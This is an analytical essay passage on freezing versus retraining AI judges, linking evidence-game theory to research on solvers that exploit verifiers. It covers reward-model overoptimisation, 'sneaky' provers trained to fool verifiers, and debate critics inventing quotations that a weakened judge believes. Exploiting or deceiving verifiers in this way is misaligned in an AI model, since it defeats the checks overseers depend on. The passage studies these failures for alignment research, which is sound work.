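Models can exploit frozen judges, which seems like a strong argument against commitment. A model that trains for long enough will find the judge's mistakes, and a frozen judge will keep making them. *RL Tango* (2025) uses this argument to support training the judge and the solver together.

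But theorists define the value of commitment by the best rule the judge could commit to, and freezing the judge only fixes the rule it already has. That rule usually comes from training the judge to be accurate on older material, so it is something like an ex post response to past advocates rather than current ones.

In the example of the dean and the professor, suppose an AI judge learned to set salaries from professors who always showed their evidence, and so came to pay 60 for silence. If the developers then froze the judge and trained advocates against it, professors with bad evidence would learn to hide it, and the expected squared error would rise from 0 to 225. Retraining the judge on the new transcripts would bring it to the best committed rule, which pays 50 for silence and has an error of 150.

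Retraining therefore helps the dean and harms the foundation. The dean's judge starts with a bad rule, and retraining can move it to the best rule and keep it there because that rule is credible. Retraining moves the foundation's judge away from the good rule it starts with because that rule is not credible. Wang's solvers exploited judges with bad rules, which is a reason to look for better rules but little evidence about whether the best one needs commitment.

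The best rule may also differ from an honest assessment of each answer. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, the provider knows what the user wants but can train the language model with any reward model, and it chooses one for the behaviour it will produce. The foundation does something similar when it refuses large projects it would like to fund.

### Can retraining find a better rule?

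Retraining often makes a judge harder to exploit. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) trained a solver with a verifier that was either frozen or trained alongside it. Results were worse with the frozen verifier on all five benchmarks. Its error rate rose as the solver improved, while the updated verifier's error rate fell.

The gains have limits. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds in which developers retrain a reward model and then train a language model against it. Exploitation became less severe over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and exploitation never disappeared. Extra training can also make a judge easier to exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a solver began to exploit a specially trained verifier after about 450 training steps, while the version without that training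 remained reliable.

Joint training may also let the advocate change the judge's rule directly, which is not a problem in ordinary evidence games. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one model both writes and verifies answers, so training it to earn more reward as a writer can make it more lenient as a verifier. *Soft-SVeRL* countered this by training the verifier on correctly labelled examples, including the model's recent failures. That was not enough by itself, so it added a penalty for approving answers that should fail.

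A shared model can also fail by making the judge's work too easy. *V₁* (2026) warns that if a verifier earns reward for correctly rejecting pairs of wrong answers, the solver may start producing empty or obviously wrong ones. This would make the verifier highly accurate but leave the solver's answers useless.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, combined freezing with retraining. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers and repeated two steps:

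1. Train a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. Freeze the verifier and train a larger prover against it. In half of the cases, the prover earns its reward for convincing, correct solutions. In the other half, it acts as a "sneaky" prover and earns its reward for convincing, incorrect ones.

The verifier therefore leads within each round, and the developers improve its rule between rounds. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool it. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, some attacks still worked until the fourth round. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

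The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to check under a 45-second time limit. The prover was less accurate than one trained only to give correct answers, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to reduce the loss by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a form that the verifier can check.

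Keeping old deceptive solutions in the training data prevents the verifier from forgetting how to reject them while the current prover is honest. But it would not lead the judge to follow the foundation's rule. Whatever mixture of silent applicants the judge trained on, either a full or a half grant would look at least as good as refusing them. The judge would learn that refusal is better only if training measured its payoff after the advocates had adapted to each rule, not just its responses to a fixed set of transcripts, old or new.

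### Where the comparison is loose

Evidence games assume that some types cannot send certain messages, but a language model can write anything. Whether its output counts as evidence depends on what the judge, or some other check, can detect. A quotation from a story is evidence if a program compares it with the text. A mathematical proof is evidence only to a judge who would notice a false step. The judge that accepted 31 as the sum of 5, 8 and 28 did not distinguish the flawed solution from a correct one, so the written solution was not evidence for that judge. Weakening a judge can therefore turn evidence into cheap talk. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic began to invent quotations and the judge often believed them.

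Debaters also have to discover the judge's rule. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that if both debaters know the rule and play optimally, the one who proposes an answer always proposes the true one, with arguments the other cannot refute. Debaters who do not know the rule have to learn it from the judge's verdicts, and they make mistakes along the way. These mistakes matter when the rule relies on a threat. The company that threatens to dismiss a silent auditor never has to do so if the auditor knows the rule, but an AI advocate that learns only from rewards would have to stay silent and be punished several times before it learned to speak.

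Training may not lead to best replies. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) assumes in its theory that one debater commits to a strategy and the other responds to it as well as possible. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play this game and found that such assumptions did not hold in practice. In one experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a critic rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the truth improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions.

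An AI judge may also give different verdicts on the same transcript. Kenton and colleagues asked their judge for eight verdicts each time and used the average as the reward. These random errors resemble noisy evidence, and noisy evidence can make commitment valuable when the judge has many possible responses. Systematic errors are more like a person's mistaken inferences from silence, and averaging does not remove them.

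Finally, developers rarely freeze a judge permanently. This may matter less in training than it would for a human institution, because a debater's reward depends on the verdicts it receives during its own training. The judge's rule only has to stay fixed for that long, unless the debater has some reason to care about what happens later. But each new generation of debaters faces the rule the judge has at that point. If the developers have retrained the judge on the previous generation's honest transcripts, its new rule may no longer reward debaters for being honest.
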